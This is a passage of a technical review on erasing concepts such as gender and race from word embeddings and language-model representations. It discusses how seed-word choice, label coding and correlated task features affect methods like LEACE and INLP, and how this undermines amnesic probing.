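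Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues erased these scores from GPT-3.5 representations of the comments. KRaM raised the probe's error by up to 76% over the best competing method, and the accuracy of detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%. The similarity measure again affected what "religion" meant. It used the angle between two lists of scores, which doesn't depend on the scores' overall size, so a comment with a low Muslim score and one with a high Muslim score count as identical if their other scores are zero.

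LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), excludes continuous concepts. It trains an orthogonal projection to make the whole distribution of representations, not just the average, the same in every category. To do this, it minimises the sum of the distances between the distributions for every pair of categories, which requires a sizeable group of examples for each label value. If the label is an exact income, hardly any two people share a value, so there are no groups large enough to compare. The paper recommends FaRM or KRaM for such cases, although FaRM itself depended on bins in the experiments above.

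### Labels with no value for absence

The two values of a binary concept can be the presence and absence of something, such as a headache, or two distinct categories, such as "male" and "female". *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as a limit on where it can use LEACE. The benchmark tests methods that estimate how much a concept influences a language model's prediction. GPT-4o writes each text from a chosen set of concept values, then writes it again with one value changed, along with whatever else that change would cause. The difference between the explained model's predictions on the two texts is the reference effect that an explanation method should reproduce.

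With LEACE, a concept's estimated effect is the difference between the predictions on the original and erased representations. Toker and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if the value 0 means that the concept is absent. They therefore apply LEACE to only one of their three datasets, in which patients describe symptoms that they may or may not have. In the other two, about job applicants and nurses, concepts such as gender and occupation change from one actual value to another, so they call erasure ill-defined there.

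The condition affects how to interpret the result, not the mathematics. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 only reverses the sign of Σxz, so LEACE produces the same eraser whichever value means "absent". The eraser moves both group averages to the overall average μ, not to the average of the texts without the symptom. If 30% of the patients are dizzy, the average dizzy text ends up 30% of the way from the average text without dizziness to the average text with it. An erased symptom is therefore closer to "unknown" than to "absent", and the same is true of an erased gender.

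The mismatch between "average" and "absent" is harmless if the goal is to prevent a linear classifier from predicting gender, but it is a problem if someone reads the change in a model's prediction as the effect of not having the concept. Toker and colleagues measured how often a method correctly identified which of two concept changes had the larger effect. On the symptom data, LEACE scored 0.46, about what random guessing would give. The best method, which looked up similar texts with the changed concept value, scored 0.75, though its average covers two more models to which they did not apply LEACE. The mismatch may contribute to LEACE's low score, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

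### Race and gender in two categories or more

Race is the usual example of a concept that needs more than two categories. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended Bolukbasi and colleagues' method from gender to race and religion. They trained word embeddings on about 56 million Reddit sentences by users in the United States. They represented race with terms for Caucasians, African Americans and Asian Americans, and religion with terms for Christians, Jews and Muslims.

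One method replaces pairs of words with sets that have one word for each group, and subtracts the set's average vector from each word's vector. The differences within a set add up to zero, so a set of three words spans at most two directions, in keeping with the k − 1 rule. The method then pools the differences from all the sets and keeps the directions that account for most of the variation, with the user choosing how many to keep.

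The measure was the average cosine distance between words for the groups and words for stereotypes, where 1 means no association. Completely removing the chosen directions raised the average from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. These figures compare the embeddings before and after removal, so they do not show what removal based on a two-way label such as "Caucasian or not" would have left behind.

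After removal, words with similar original biases still tended to be neighbours, but this tendency weakened when Manzini and colleagues removed more directions. They also point out that a single gender direction has a male end and a female end, but no line has a separate end for each of three groups. With several groups, they could therefore measure the size of a word's bias but not the extremes of each group.

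*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* used three categories for gender in word embeddings: male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. Before erasure, a neural-network probe separating two genders and another separating all three categories were both 100% accurate. After the strongest version of LEOPARD, which left 125 of the 300 dimensions, the two-gender probe was 51.8% accurate (chance is 50%) and the three-category probe was 36.3% accurate (chance is 33.3%).

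Adding neutral words as a third category changes what counts as gender. A linear eraser fitted to male-biased and female-biased words alone removes only what distinguishes those two groups. With the third category, it also removes what distinguishes neutral words from both kinds of gendered words. If gendered words are more often people's names, for example, erasure also removes some of the information about names. Coding the words as −1, 0 and 1 would give a single direction and could miss the difference between neutral and gendered words, just as coding age as a number missed the 40-year-olds.

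Adding categories can also widen a concept beyond what its name suggests. For the Jigsaw comments, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also erased "gender" as a list of eight scores: female, male, transgender, other gender, heterosexual, bisexual, "homosexual, gay, or lesbian" and other sexual orientation. Half of these are sexual orientations, so an eraser fitted to the list also removes information about orientation. An eraser fitted to "female" and "male" would remove that information only to the extent that it covaried with those labels. After the eight-score erasure, the accuracy of detecting toxic comments fell from 91.9% to 90.1%.

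The table compares ways of coding the two attributes in these datasets. The tweets come from DIAL, whose "race" label records whether a tweet is in African American English or Standard American English. The last column applies the rule for linear erasers, whichever method the researchers used.

| Attribute and data | Recorded label | Most directions the label requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, web biographies | Female or male | 1 |
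| Gender, word embeddings in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* | Male-biased, female-biased or neutral | 2 |
| Gender, Jigsaw comments in Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Eight scores | 8 |
| Race, DIAL tweets | One of two dialects | 1 |
| Race, nurse interviews in Toker and colleagues | African American, Hispanic, White or Asian | 3 |
| Race, UCI Crimes | African American share of a community | 1 |

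The four races in the nurse interviews are coded 0 to 3. A linear eraser that treated these codes as numbers instead of categories would delete one direction rather than up to three, and that direction would depend on the arbitrary order of the codes.

Erasing the extra directions removes only a small part of a representation with hundreds of coordinates, but estimating them introduces errors. Each direction depends on the average of a particular group, and if a group has only a few dozen texts, its average also reflects the topics of those texts. Separate labels for small groups therefore protect people who would remain recognisable under a merged category, but also make the eraser more likely to remove an unrelated topic.

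## Replacing the word pairs that define a concept

When seed words replace a label column, choosing different words can change the concept direction. Researchers can test this by swapping the words while keeping the embedding, vocabulary and formula the same. Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2022 and concern gender in word embeddings.

### How ten pairs become one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used an embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News articles. Before combining their ten pairs, they checked whether each one matched people's idea of gender. They had collected two lists from crowd workers, one of words gendered by definition and one of stereotypes. From these lists they took the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often, and they used each pair to sort them. With the pair *she*–*he*, for example, they counted a word as female if its vector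 was closer to *she* than to *he*. The table gives the share of words that each pair sorted correctly.

| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
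| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Every pair did much better than the 50% expected by chance, but they did not all capture the same thing. Mary–John was better at stereotypes than at definitions, while female–male was the worst of the ten at stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not expect the ten differences to be parallel, because different pairs carry different biases, some words have several meanings, and word counts in any finite collection of text vary somewhat by chance.

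To combine the pairs, they subtracted each pair's average from its two words. This removes what the words share, such as daughters and sons both being somebody's child, and leaves each word with half of their difference, in opposite directions. A principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these remainders vary most. This first component explained the majority of the variance, far more than any other. With ten random vectors, the variance explained fell much more gradually from one component to the next. They concluded that a single direction captures most of gender, though they allowed that the true subspace could have more dimensions.

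The pairs can differ considerably in direction and still produce this result. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) reports an average cosine of 0.5 between the differences of these ten pairs in the Google News embedding, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. Suppose that all ten differences have length 1 and that every two of them have a cosine of exactly 0.5. The first component is then the direction of their average, and it accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55% of the variance, while each of the other nine accounts for 5%. Any two differences are 60 degrees apart, and each is 42 degrees from the dominant direction.

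Deleting that direction would leave 45% of the squared distance between *she* and *he*. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the rest in a separate step for chosen pairs, so that the two words differ only along the gender direction. They warned that this step also removes useful distinctions, such as the extra meaning *grandfather* has as a verb.

### Swapping one pair for another

Zhang and colleagues used each of the ten pairs separately to score 320 professions as female or male. One of their scores, RIPA, is the profession's position along the pair's difference after the difference is scaled to length 1. Projection multiplies this same weighted sum by the direction and subtracts the result from the profession's vector. *Surgeon* has a male RIPA score with *she*–*he* and a female one with *woman*–*man*. Erasing gender with the first pair would therefore move *surgeon* toward the female side,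 and erasing it with the second would move it toward the male side.

Only about a quarter of the professions were on the same side for all ten pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.42 for RIPA and ranged from 0.29 to 0.45 across their scoring methods. Replacing *man*–*woman* with *king*–*queen* moved 91 of the 320 professions to the other side.

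Geometry alone predicts most of this. If the professions' vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two seed directions 60 degrees apart would put a third of the professions on opposite sides, and all ten pairs would agree on only 2 in 11 (18%). The ten pairs agreed on slightly more of the actual professions. In Zhang and colleagues' data, pairs with more similar difference vectors also agreed more often about the professions.

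Some of these reversals matter little for erasure, because erasure barely moves a word whose score is close to zero, whether the score is positive or negative. But on average, two-thirds of the switches from one word pair to another changed a profession's RIPA score by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary.

Small changes in spelling had similar effects. When Zhang and colleagues capitalised the seed words, changing *she*–*he* to *She*–*He*, the average kappa between the two versions was 0.43 for RIPA. For *gal*–*guy* it was 0.04. They also kept the pairs fixed and changed the form of the profession words, using the 230 whose other forms were in the vocabulary. The kappa with the original form was 0.52 for plurals, 0.55 for capitalised words and 0.32 for words in all capitals. With a second score, also based on *she*–*he*, *surgeon* was male and *surgeons* was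 female.

Pairs also differed in which stereotypes they captured. Zhang and colleagues tested 58 words from a psychological inventory of traits that people consider desirable in women or in men, such as *compassionate* and *assertive*. The predictions from *mother*–*father* agreed best with the inventory, with a kappa of 0.45 for RIPA. The kappa for *woman*–*man* was 0.09, and agreement for *girl*–*boy* was slightly worse than chance. Someone who wanted to erase stereotypes about character would get quite different results from pairs that all seem to mean "female and male".

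### Lists with the same name

Researchers usually take their seed words from earlier papers, dictionaries, crowd workers, census data or their own judgment. In *Bad Seeds* (2021), Maria Antoniak and David Mimno collected 178 seed sets from eighteen highly cited papers and argued that the sets need checking. In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues repeated their experiments. They had to rewrite the code, and they trained new embeddings on New York Times articles, Wikipedia and two genres of book reviews.

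Six of the sets stand for "female", and they vary widely. The set from Bolukbasi and colleagues has nine everyday words and a name. Another includes *empress*, *witch* and *stewardess*. A third lists occupations that people associate with women, including *nurse*, *librarians* and *baker*, and has no word that means "woman". Erasing gender with that set would target occupations that a user might want to keep.

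van der Togt and colleagues measured how close the average vector of each set was to the word *unpleasantness*, and the results varied greatly from set to set. This shows that the sets are not interchangeable, but it says less about erasure, because the test uses only the female words. An eraser uses the difference between female and male words, which cancels whatever the two sides have in common.

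In a second experiment, van der Togt and colleagues examined the direction itself. They kept Bolukbasi and colleagues' twenty words but shuffled the partners, so that *herself* went with *man* and *daughter* with *he*. They then ranked the whole vocabulary of the newspaper articles along the first component. With the original pairs, female words were at one end and male words at the other. With the shuffled pairs, gendered words still stood out, but *she* and *his* were next to each other at the same end. Pairs of random words gave a direction with no gendered words at either end.

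The shuffled pairs failed because *herself* and *man* differ in grammar as well as gender, and a principal component can pick up the grammatical difference. Shuffling doesn't affect methods that compare averages, such as Mean Projection, because the average of the female words minus the average of the male words is the same however the words are paired. For the same reason, careful pairing doesn't help these methods cancel other differences between the words. Those differences cancel only when the female and male lists are balanced in those respects.

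van der Togt and colleagues also computed a score they call coherence, which is high if the two seed sets end up far apart when all words are ranked along their direction. Kinship words for women and men scored 0.968 out of 1. But two sets of random words, one with *know* and *believe* and the other with *governor* and *mayor*, scored 1.000. Coherence shows that a direction separates the seed words, which doesn't guarantee that it corresponds to the concept the user had in mind.

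### Averages over many pairs

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about seed pairs in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They collected 23 pairs from two earlier papers and trained embeddings on Wikipedia and two Reddit forums, using two algorithms and 32 random starting points for each. The pairs gave generally consistent scores, with Cronbach's alpha mostly above the usual threshold of 0.7. Psychologists use this statistic to check whether the questions in a test measure the same thing.

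This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because alpha rises with the number of items. If n pairs give scores with equal variance and an average correlation of r, alpha is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 gives an alpha of about 0.7, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.96. So a high alpha means the average over 23 pairs is reliable, but single pairs may still disagree.

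Averages over many words can also hide changes in individual words. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) averaged the differences of five pairs to get a gender axis in each of 12 language models, then scored 103,428 English words and phrases. More masculine terms tended to be more abstract, with an average correlation of −0.17 between masculinity and people's ratings of concreteness. They cite their own earlier work as evidence that the axis is robust to the choice of pairs. For Mandarin Chinese, Dutch, Estonian and Persian, which differ in whether their grammar marks gender, they built the axis from kinship and role words and analyzed how sensitive their results were to the choice of pairs. The correlation with concreteness ranged from −0.11 to −0.27 across the four languages.

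A correlation over a hundred thousand terms can stay the same even if many terms change sides, so this robustness is consistent with the reversals among professions. If masculine terms are more abstract on average, deleting the gender axis also removes some information about abstractness, even though none of the five word pairs is about abstraction.

### The case for one dominant direction

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, provide the main evidence that different seed words lead to similar directions. They trained an embedding on 4.57 billion words of Wikipedia text and found a dominant first component for ordinary gendered pairs. They then replaced the pairs with the ten most common female and ten most common male names, leaving out ambiguous ones such as *Hope*, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. The cosine between the resulting direction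 and the one from ordinary pairs was 0.809, and they report similarly high values for other datasets.

The direction from names and the direction from ordinary pairs have a cosine of 0.809, which is an angle of 36 degrees. If any two difference vectors, from the same list of ten pairs or from different lists, had a cosine of 0.5, the averages of the two lists would have a cosine of 0.5/0.55 = 0.91, or an angle of 25 degrees. The larger angle for names suggests that they add something ordinary pairs lack, though the comparison is rough because the embeddings differ. The two directions are much closer than random vectors would be, but deleting the one from ordinary pairs would still leave 59% of the length of the one from names.

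The dominant direction also depends on the text. Dev and Phillips took 75 word pairs, such as *he* and *she*, swapped each occurrence in Wikipedia with probability one half, and retrained the embedding. The first component then stood out less from the others. When they instead swapped every occurrence, two components became much larger than the rest. They concluded that the swaps miss signs of gender that are more implicit.

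Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, repeated the analysis on three widely used embeddings, GloVe, word2vec and FastText. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the pair differences, and the first five accounted for nearly 80%. Deleting the first component reduced direct bias, the average distance of neutral words from zero along the gender direction, to almost zero. This was to be expected, since direct bias is measured along the deleted direction.

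Kresin and colleagues also used a test called WEAT, which compares how close two groups of words are to two lists of reference words. As they deleted more components, the scores rose and fell but did not disappear, which they took as evidence that such associations are spread over many dimensions. A simpler possible explanation is that WEAT uses a different gender direction from the deleted one. For word vectors of equal length, the score measures position along the line that joins the averages of the two reference lists, and that line is a gender direction if the lists contain gendered words.

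The two bodies of evidence are consistent if each pair's difference consists of a part shared by all pairs and a part specific to that pair. The shared part would explain why every list has a dominant component, and the specific parts would explain why single pairs disagree. It is still unclear how much of the shared part is gender in the sense the user intends. The most male words in Dev and Phillips's embedding included *congressman*, *sir* and the misspelling *suceeded*, which may be there because Wikipedia often describes men who succeeded one another in office. The most female words included *maid* and *seductive*.

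To test further how much the choice of list matters, a researcher could build a direction from each of several lists, delete each direction separately, and train a probe after each deletion to predict the gender of words that appear in none of the lists. If the probe did equally badly each time, the choice of list would matter little for erasing the gender label. The researcher would also have to check whether the same occupations and character traits survived each deletion.

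### Scores and the direction that erasure deletes

Some of these studies measured how seed words affect the scores of other words, and some measured the direction itself.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Evidence about scores | Evidence about the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Single pairs and word forms | Side and size for 320 professions | Cosines between pair differences |
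| van der Togt and colleagues | Seed sets and pairing | Similarity of "female" sets to one word | Variance shares and word rankings |
| Du and colleagues | 23 pairs, training runs and scoring rules | Consistency of scores | None |
| Dev and Phillips | Names instead of ordinary pairs | Bias tests after deletion | Cosine between the two directions |
| Kresin and colleagues | Number of deleted components | Two bias measures after deletion | Variance shares |
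| Guilbeault and Desikan | Languages and language models | Link between gender and concreteness | None |

A word's RIPA score is its position along the direction defined by a word pair. If two pairs give a word different scores, erasers built from those pairs will move the word by different amounts. Averaging a word's positions over several pairs is equivalent to measuring its position along the average difference, as long as the differences keep their original lengths. The consistency that Du and colleagues found for averaged scores is therefore indirect evidence that a direction from many pairs is more stable than one from a single pair.

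This evidence is limited, because two directions can give similar scores to 320 professions and different scores to the rest of the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues and Du and colleagues both use a score that counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours are female or male, which has no equivalent in a projection. Du and colleagues found low consistency between scoring rules, so a result for one rule may not hold for another. Most of these experiments used word vectors, and their numbers do not carry over to a language model's representations of whole texts.

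### Why meaning, ambiguity and frequency shift the direction

The part of each pair's difference that is specific to that pair comes from how people use its two words. *Gal* and *guy* are more casual than *she* and *he*. *Mother* and *father* appear in texts about families, which may be why they matched the trait inventory better than other pairs. Names carry information about race, nationality and age, as Dev and Phillips show, so a direction computed from names may include these attributes if the female and male names differ in them.

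Ambiguity adds meanings that have nothing to do with the concept. A word embedding gives *man* a single vector for all its uses, which one can picture as a weighted average. Suppose 70% of that average comes from uses that mean a male person, with vector m, and 30% from uses that mean humanity, with vector h. If *woman* has the vector f, then

man − woman = 0.7(m − f) + 0.3(h − f).

The first term is the intended difference, and the second points from women to humanity in general. Deleting this direction would remove part of the distinction between women and people. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations with *she*–*he* instead of *woman*–*man* partly because *man* can also mean mankind. Even *male* fell on the female side of their gender direction, though less far along than *female*, and they suggested that phrases such as "male nurse" might be the reason.

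Du and colleagues found that a word's number of dictionary senses had almost no effect on whether its score stayed the same when they retrained the embedding. Retraining measures chance variation between runs, so it would not detect the shift described here, because the extra meanings of *man* would pull the direction the same way in every run.

Frequency does affect chance variation. Rare words appear in few sentences, so their vectors depend more on which sentences those happen to be. Du and colleagues found that more frequent words had more reliable scores after retraining. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the share of words with poor reliability was about ten times as high in the full vocabulary as among 10,000 common words. Singular pairs such as *boy*–*girl* were also more reliable than plural ones such as *boys*–*girls*.

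Using more pairs reduces this noise and dilutes the extra meanings of any one word, but it does not remove a difference that most pairs share. If the female words in a list are usually rarer than the male ones, as *postwoman* probably is compared with *postman*, the average difference may partly reflect frequency. Adding more such pairs would make the estimated direction steadier, but it would still point partly toward rare words.

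## Experiments that vary the correlation between concept and task

An eraser's direction can tilt toward a correlated feature, such as a profession, whether word lists or labels define the concept. The most direct way to test how much this matters is to vary the correlation level κ and measure the effect of erasure. Kumar and colleagues did this in 2022 for INLP and adversarial removal, two methods that depend on a probe. They proved that a probe can use task features even when it doesn't need them, then ran both methods on classifiers that gained nothing from using the concept.

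### Why an accurate probe still uses task features

Kumar and colleagues chose a setting that favours the probe. The representation splits neatly into concept features, which change when the concept changes, and task features. The concept features alone perfectly separate the two values of the concept label z. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which separates the labels with the straight boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. That distance is the margin, and the nearest examples are the margin points. Logistic regression on perfectly separable data approaches the same boundary if training continues long enough.

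Lemma 3.1 shows that a probe in this setting may use task features even though concept features alone can make it 100% accurate. The maximum-margin probe trained on all the features gives some weight to the task features if the representation is centred on zero and the task features also separate z among the margin points of the best probe that uses only concept features.

The proof constructs a probe with a larger margin. It multiplies the weights on the concept features by a number α slightly below 1 and adds a weight on a task direction that separates the margin points, keeping the length of the weight vector the same. If that length is 1 and α is 0.99, each margin point loses 1% of its distance from the boundary, but the task direction gets a weight of √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14. The loss shrinks faster than the gain as α approaches 1, so when α is close enough to 1, every margin point ends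 up farther from the boundary. The other examples may move closer, but they started farther away, so a small enough change keeps them outside the old margin.

In an invented example, the two coordinates are again gendered words and hospital vocabulary, and the biographies of female professors and male nurses contain more gendered words than those of female nurses and male professors.

| Group | Gendered words, hospital vocabulary | After deleting the probe's direction |
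|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Male professors | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| Female professors | (2, −1) | (0.8, −1.6) |
| Male nurses | (−2, 1) | (−0.8, 1.6) |

A probe that uses only gendered words has a margin of 1, and its margin points are the female nurses and male professors. These groups also differ in hospital vocabulary, so the lemma applies. The maximum-margin probe has weights (0.89, 0.45), so it is tilted 27 degrees toward hospital vocabulary and has a larger margin of 1.34.

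If the female professors were at (1, −1) and the male nurses at (−1, 1), all four groups would be margin points. Hospital vocabulary could not separate the women from the men in these groups, so the probe would use only gendered words. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the concept has a single coordinate, the condition on the margin points is necessary as well as sufficient.

### What INLP and adversarial removal do with such a probe

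INLP deletes the direction of its probe. Theorem 3.2 describes the damage if that direction contains task features. Write x_c for the concept features, x_t for the task features, and w_c and w_t for the probe's weights on them, scaled to a total length of 1. After one step, the task features are

x_t − (w_c·x_c + w_t·x_t) w_t.

This expression contains x_c, so the projection mixes information about the concept into the task features. In the table, all nurses have a value of 1 on hospital vocabulary before the projection. Afterward, female nurses have 0.4 and male nurses have 1.6. The projection therefore makes the score of a profession classifier that uses only hospital vocabulary depend on gender, even though the classifier itself has not changed. Later steps cannot undo the mixing, because the projection discards the information needed to do so.

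The theorem also covers a probe that gives the concept features no weight. In that case, INLP damages the task features and leaves the concept untouched. Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because it requires the task features to separate z across the whole dataset with a larger margin than any probe that uses the concept features.

The last part of the theorem is that enough steps can reduce the whole representation to zero. In the example, this takes two steps. The first leaves every biography on a single line, and if most nurses are women, a new probe can still predict gender from a biography's position on that line. Deleting this second direction leaves every biography at (0, 0). This is close to simple counting, since deleting d independent directions from a representation with d coordinates always leaves zero. Experiments have to show whether INLP destroys the information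 needed for the task before it removes the concept.

Theorem 3.3 concerns adversarial removal, where training adjusts a linear layer on top of a fixed representation. The task classifier uses one number from this layer, and the adversary tries to predict z from the same number. Ideally, the number would depend only on task features. The theorem shows that a layer that also uses concept features can give the task classifier a larger margin without changing the adversary's accuracy. The accuracy stays the same because the adversary's guesses depend only on the number's sign, and both layers give every example the correct sign for the task.

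The adversary's accuracy therefore cannot be used to tell which layer training has found. The combined training objective favours the layer that uses the concept if the task and concept labels also agree on the margin points of the clean task classifier and the concept features predict the task label strongly enough at those points.

### How the experiments controlled the correlation

The theorems assume maximum-margin training and a neatly divided representation. The experiments drop these assumptions and use three real datasets and an artificial one.

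| Dataset | Task label y | Concept label z |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | Whether the second sentence contradicts the first | Whether the second sentence has a negation word, such as *nobody* or *never* |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | The author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | The author's race, as labeled automatically |
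| Synthetic-Text | Whether a sentence contains number words | Whether the sentence is long |

Kumar and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from each real dataset and made 1,000 artificial ones, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They varied κ by changing how many examples of each combination of labels they included. At κ = 0.8 on MultiNLI, four out of five pairs are either contradictions with a negation word or non-contradictions without one.

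Kumar and colleagues also needed classifiers that INLP should not affect, so they trained each one on examples that all had the same concept label, such as sentence pairs without negation words or tweets by women. They call these classifiers "clean" because the concept cannot help to predict the task in such data. For the real datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, together with a linear classifier. They froze both, fitted INLP on data with a chosen κ, and measured the frozen classifier's accuracy after every step. If INLP removed only the concept, the accuracy would not change.

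### How INLP damaged clean classifiers

On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the clean classifier to random guessing at every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% (random guessing gives 50%). On the synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, including 0.5, and it fell faster at higher κ. Since the concept and the task are unrelated at κ = 0.5, correlation between the labels cannot explain the drop there. The drop may come from the small dataset or from running INLP for many steps.

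A separate test of the probes explains the result on MultiNLI. When Kumar and colleagues trained a probe to detect negation in a clean classifier's representations, it was about 50% accurate at κ = 0.5, so it could not detect negation. Its accuracy rose with κ because it could use the contradiction signal to predict whether a pair contained a negation word. INLP therefore deleted the contradiction signal, since the representations contained almost no negation signal to remove. Most representations contain at least some of the concept being erased, so this experiment shows the effect at its strongest.

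Stopping INLP as soon as the task accuracy drops doesn't prevent the problem. In the synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues changed the length of sentences and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed, which they call ΔProb. At κ = 0.8, the accuracy first dropped at the seventh step of INLP, when ΔProb was about 25%, higher than before INLP started. Stopping there would leave a classifier that relied more on sentence length than the original did, as the mixing in Theorem 3.2 predicts.

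A frozen classifier can also fail because a projection moves its input, even if the input still contains the information it needs. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and retrained the final classifier after every step. Accuracy dropped less, but at κ above 0.8 it still fell by more than 20% on the synthetic task, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE. At κ = 0.8 on the synthetic task, accuracy now first dropped at the ninth step, where ΔProb was about 10%.

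### The spuriousness score

Real texts rarely allow the direct test used on the synthetic task, so Kumar and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the two labels. It uses the minority groups, the examples where the usual association between task and concept fails. On MultiNLI, these are the contradictions without negation words and the non-contradictions with them. A classifier that relies on negation will often be wrong about them. The score of a classifier f is

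ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f / Acc*|,

where Acc_f is the classifier's accuracy on the minority groups and Acc* is that of a clean classifier on the same groups. If the clean classifier is right on 80% of them and the tested one on 60%, the score is 0.25.

To check the score, they compared it with ΔProb on the synthetic task after adversarial removal. The correlation was 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 0.95 when 30% were wrong. The reported p-values, 0.04 and 0.003, are consistent with about six data points in each case, so the check uses only about a dozen values from one synthetic task. It does not cover classifiers after INLP.

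The score also rises when a classifier gets worse for reasons unrelated to the concept. A classifier that INLP has reduced to random guessing is right on 50% of the examples in the minority groups. If the clean accuracy is 80%, it scores 0.375, even though random guesses don't use the concept. The score is easiest to interpret when the classifier's overall accuracy is still high.

Kumar and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero. On the other three datasets, it did not reduce the score significantly. None of the adversary strengths they tried, from 0.00001 to 2, brought the score to zero.

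Adversarial training also raised the score of initially clean classifiers on MultiNLI and, when some labels were wrong, on the synthetic task. When all the synthetic labels were correct, the score was zero after either kind of training. When 10% or 30% were wrong, only adversarial training made the classifier use sentence length. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this reliance on length.

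In the adversarial experiments, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level above 50% that rose with κ. Kumar and colleagues point out that this would happen even after perfect removal, because someone who knows the task label can guess the concept label correctly with probability κ. They add that a probe accuracy of κ does not show that the concept features are gone.

He and colleagues derive the same limit for the AUROC. Predicting the concept from the task label alone gives an AUROC of at most 1/2 + |β|/2, where β is the difference in how often the task label is positive between examples with and without the concept. When both labels are evenly split, β equals 2κ − 1, so the limit is κ. They prove that an AUROC above the limit requires information beyond the task label, but that an AUROC below it does not rule out such information.

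### Why a drop in task accuracy does not show that a model used the concept

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a concept by erasing it with INLP and measuring how much the model's performance drops. This test would wrongly indicate that the clean classifiers relied on negation or gender. They had no reason to use either concept, but their accuracy still collapsed after INLP.

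One reason for such false positives is that erasure removes correlated task features. Another is that INLP may delete so many directions that the network would perform worse whichever ones were deleted. Belrose and colleagues saw this when they repeated amnesic probing on BERT, with parts of speech as the concept. After 20 steps, INLP had reduced the rank of the representation (its number of independent directions) by 360, nearly half of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE, which deletes far fewer directions, had its largest effect at layer 11.

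To control for the number of directions INLP deletes, one can delete the same number of random directions. If INLP hurts the model much more than random deletion does, the damage comes from something specific about INLP's directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the original experiments with this control. The table compares the model's accuracy at predicting words after each kind of deletion.

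| Concept and study | Random directions | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations, original study | 12% | 7% |
| Grammatical relations, repetition | 5% | 9% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech, original study | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech, repetition | 4.8% | 14.6% |

In the original study, the gap for parts of speech suggested that the model needed them to predict words. In the replication, random deletion hurt the model more than INLP did, so the drop after INLP is not evidence that the model used parts of speech. The 2025 paper recommends including such control tests in every amnesic probing experiment.

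Even a convincing gap between INLP and random deletion doesn't solve the problem that Kumar and colleagues found. Random directions have no special relation to the task, but INLP's directions may contain task features that correlate with the concept. A clean classifier could pass the control and still give a false positive. To rule this out, a researcher would also need to know whether the concept and the task are related in the data used to fit the eraser.

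The opposite error also occurs. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an experiment on controlled sentence pairs whose correct answers depend on only two features. Erasing both left the model's accuracy mostly unchanged. The paper calls this highly unexpected and suggests that amnesic probing may have failed, though the model may also have found an unrelated shortcut that predicts the answers just as well.

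Accuracy after INLP can also be misleading when researchers cross-validate a new probe on the same dataset they used to fit INLP. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) shows that the probe's accuracy in predicting the removed concept can then fall far below chance. With bag-of-words representations, which only count words, it fell to zero almost immediately.

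This probably happens because INLP makes the two groups' averages roughly equal over the whole dataset. If the women in one held-out part are slightly to one side of the average, the remaining women must be slightly to the other side. A probe trained on the rest learns the reversed difference and gets the held-out part wrong. A probe for a task label that nearly matches the concept label would fail in the same way, which could look like a large loss of task information.

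Another approach is to change the concept to a different value instead of erasing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares both types of intervention by how completely they change the target concept and how little they change anything else. All the methods showed a tradeoff between the two. Changing the concept to another value was more complete and more reliable than removing it, even between methods that were otherwise nearly identical.

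### Which findings extend to covariance methods

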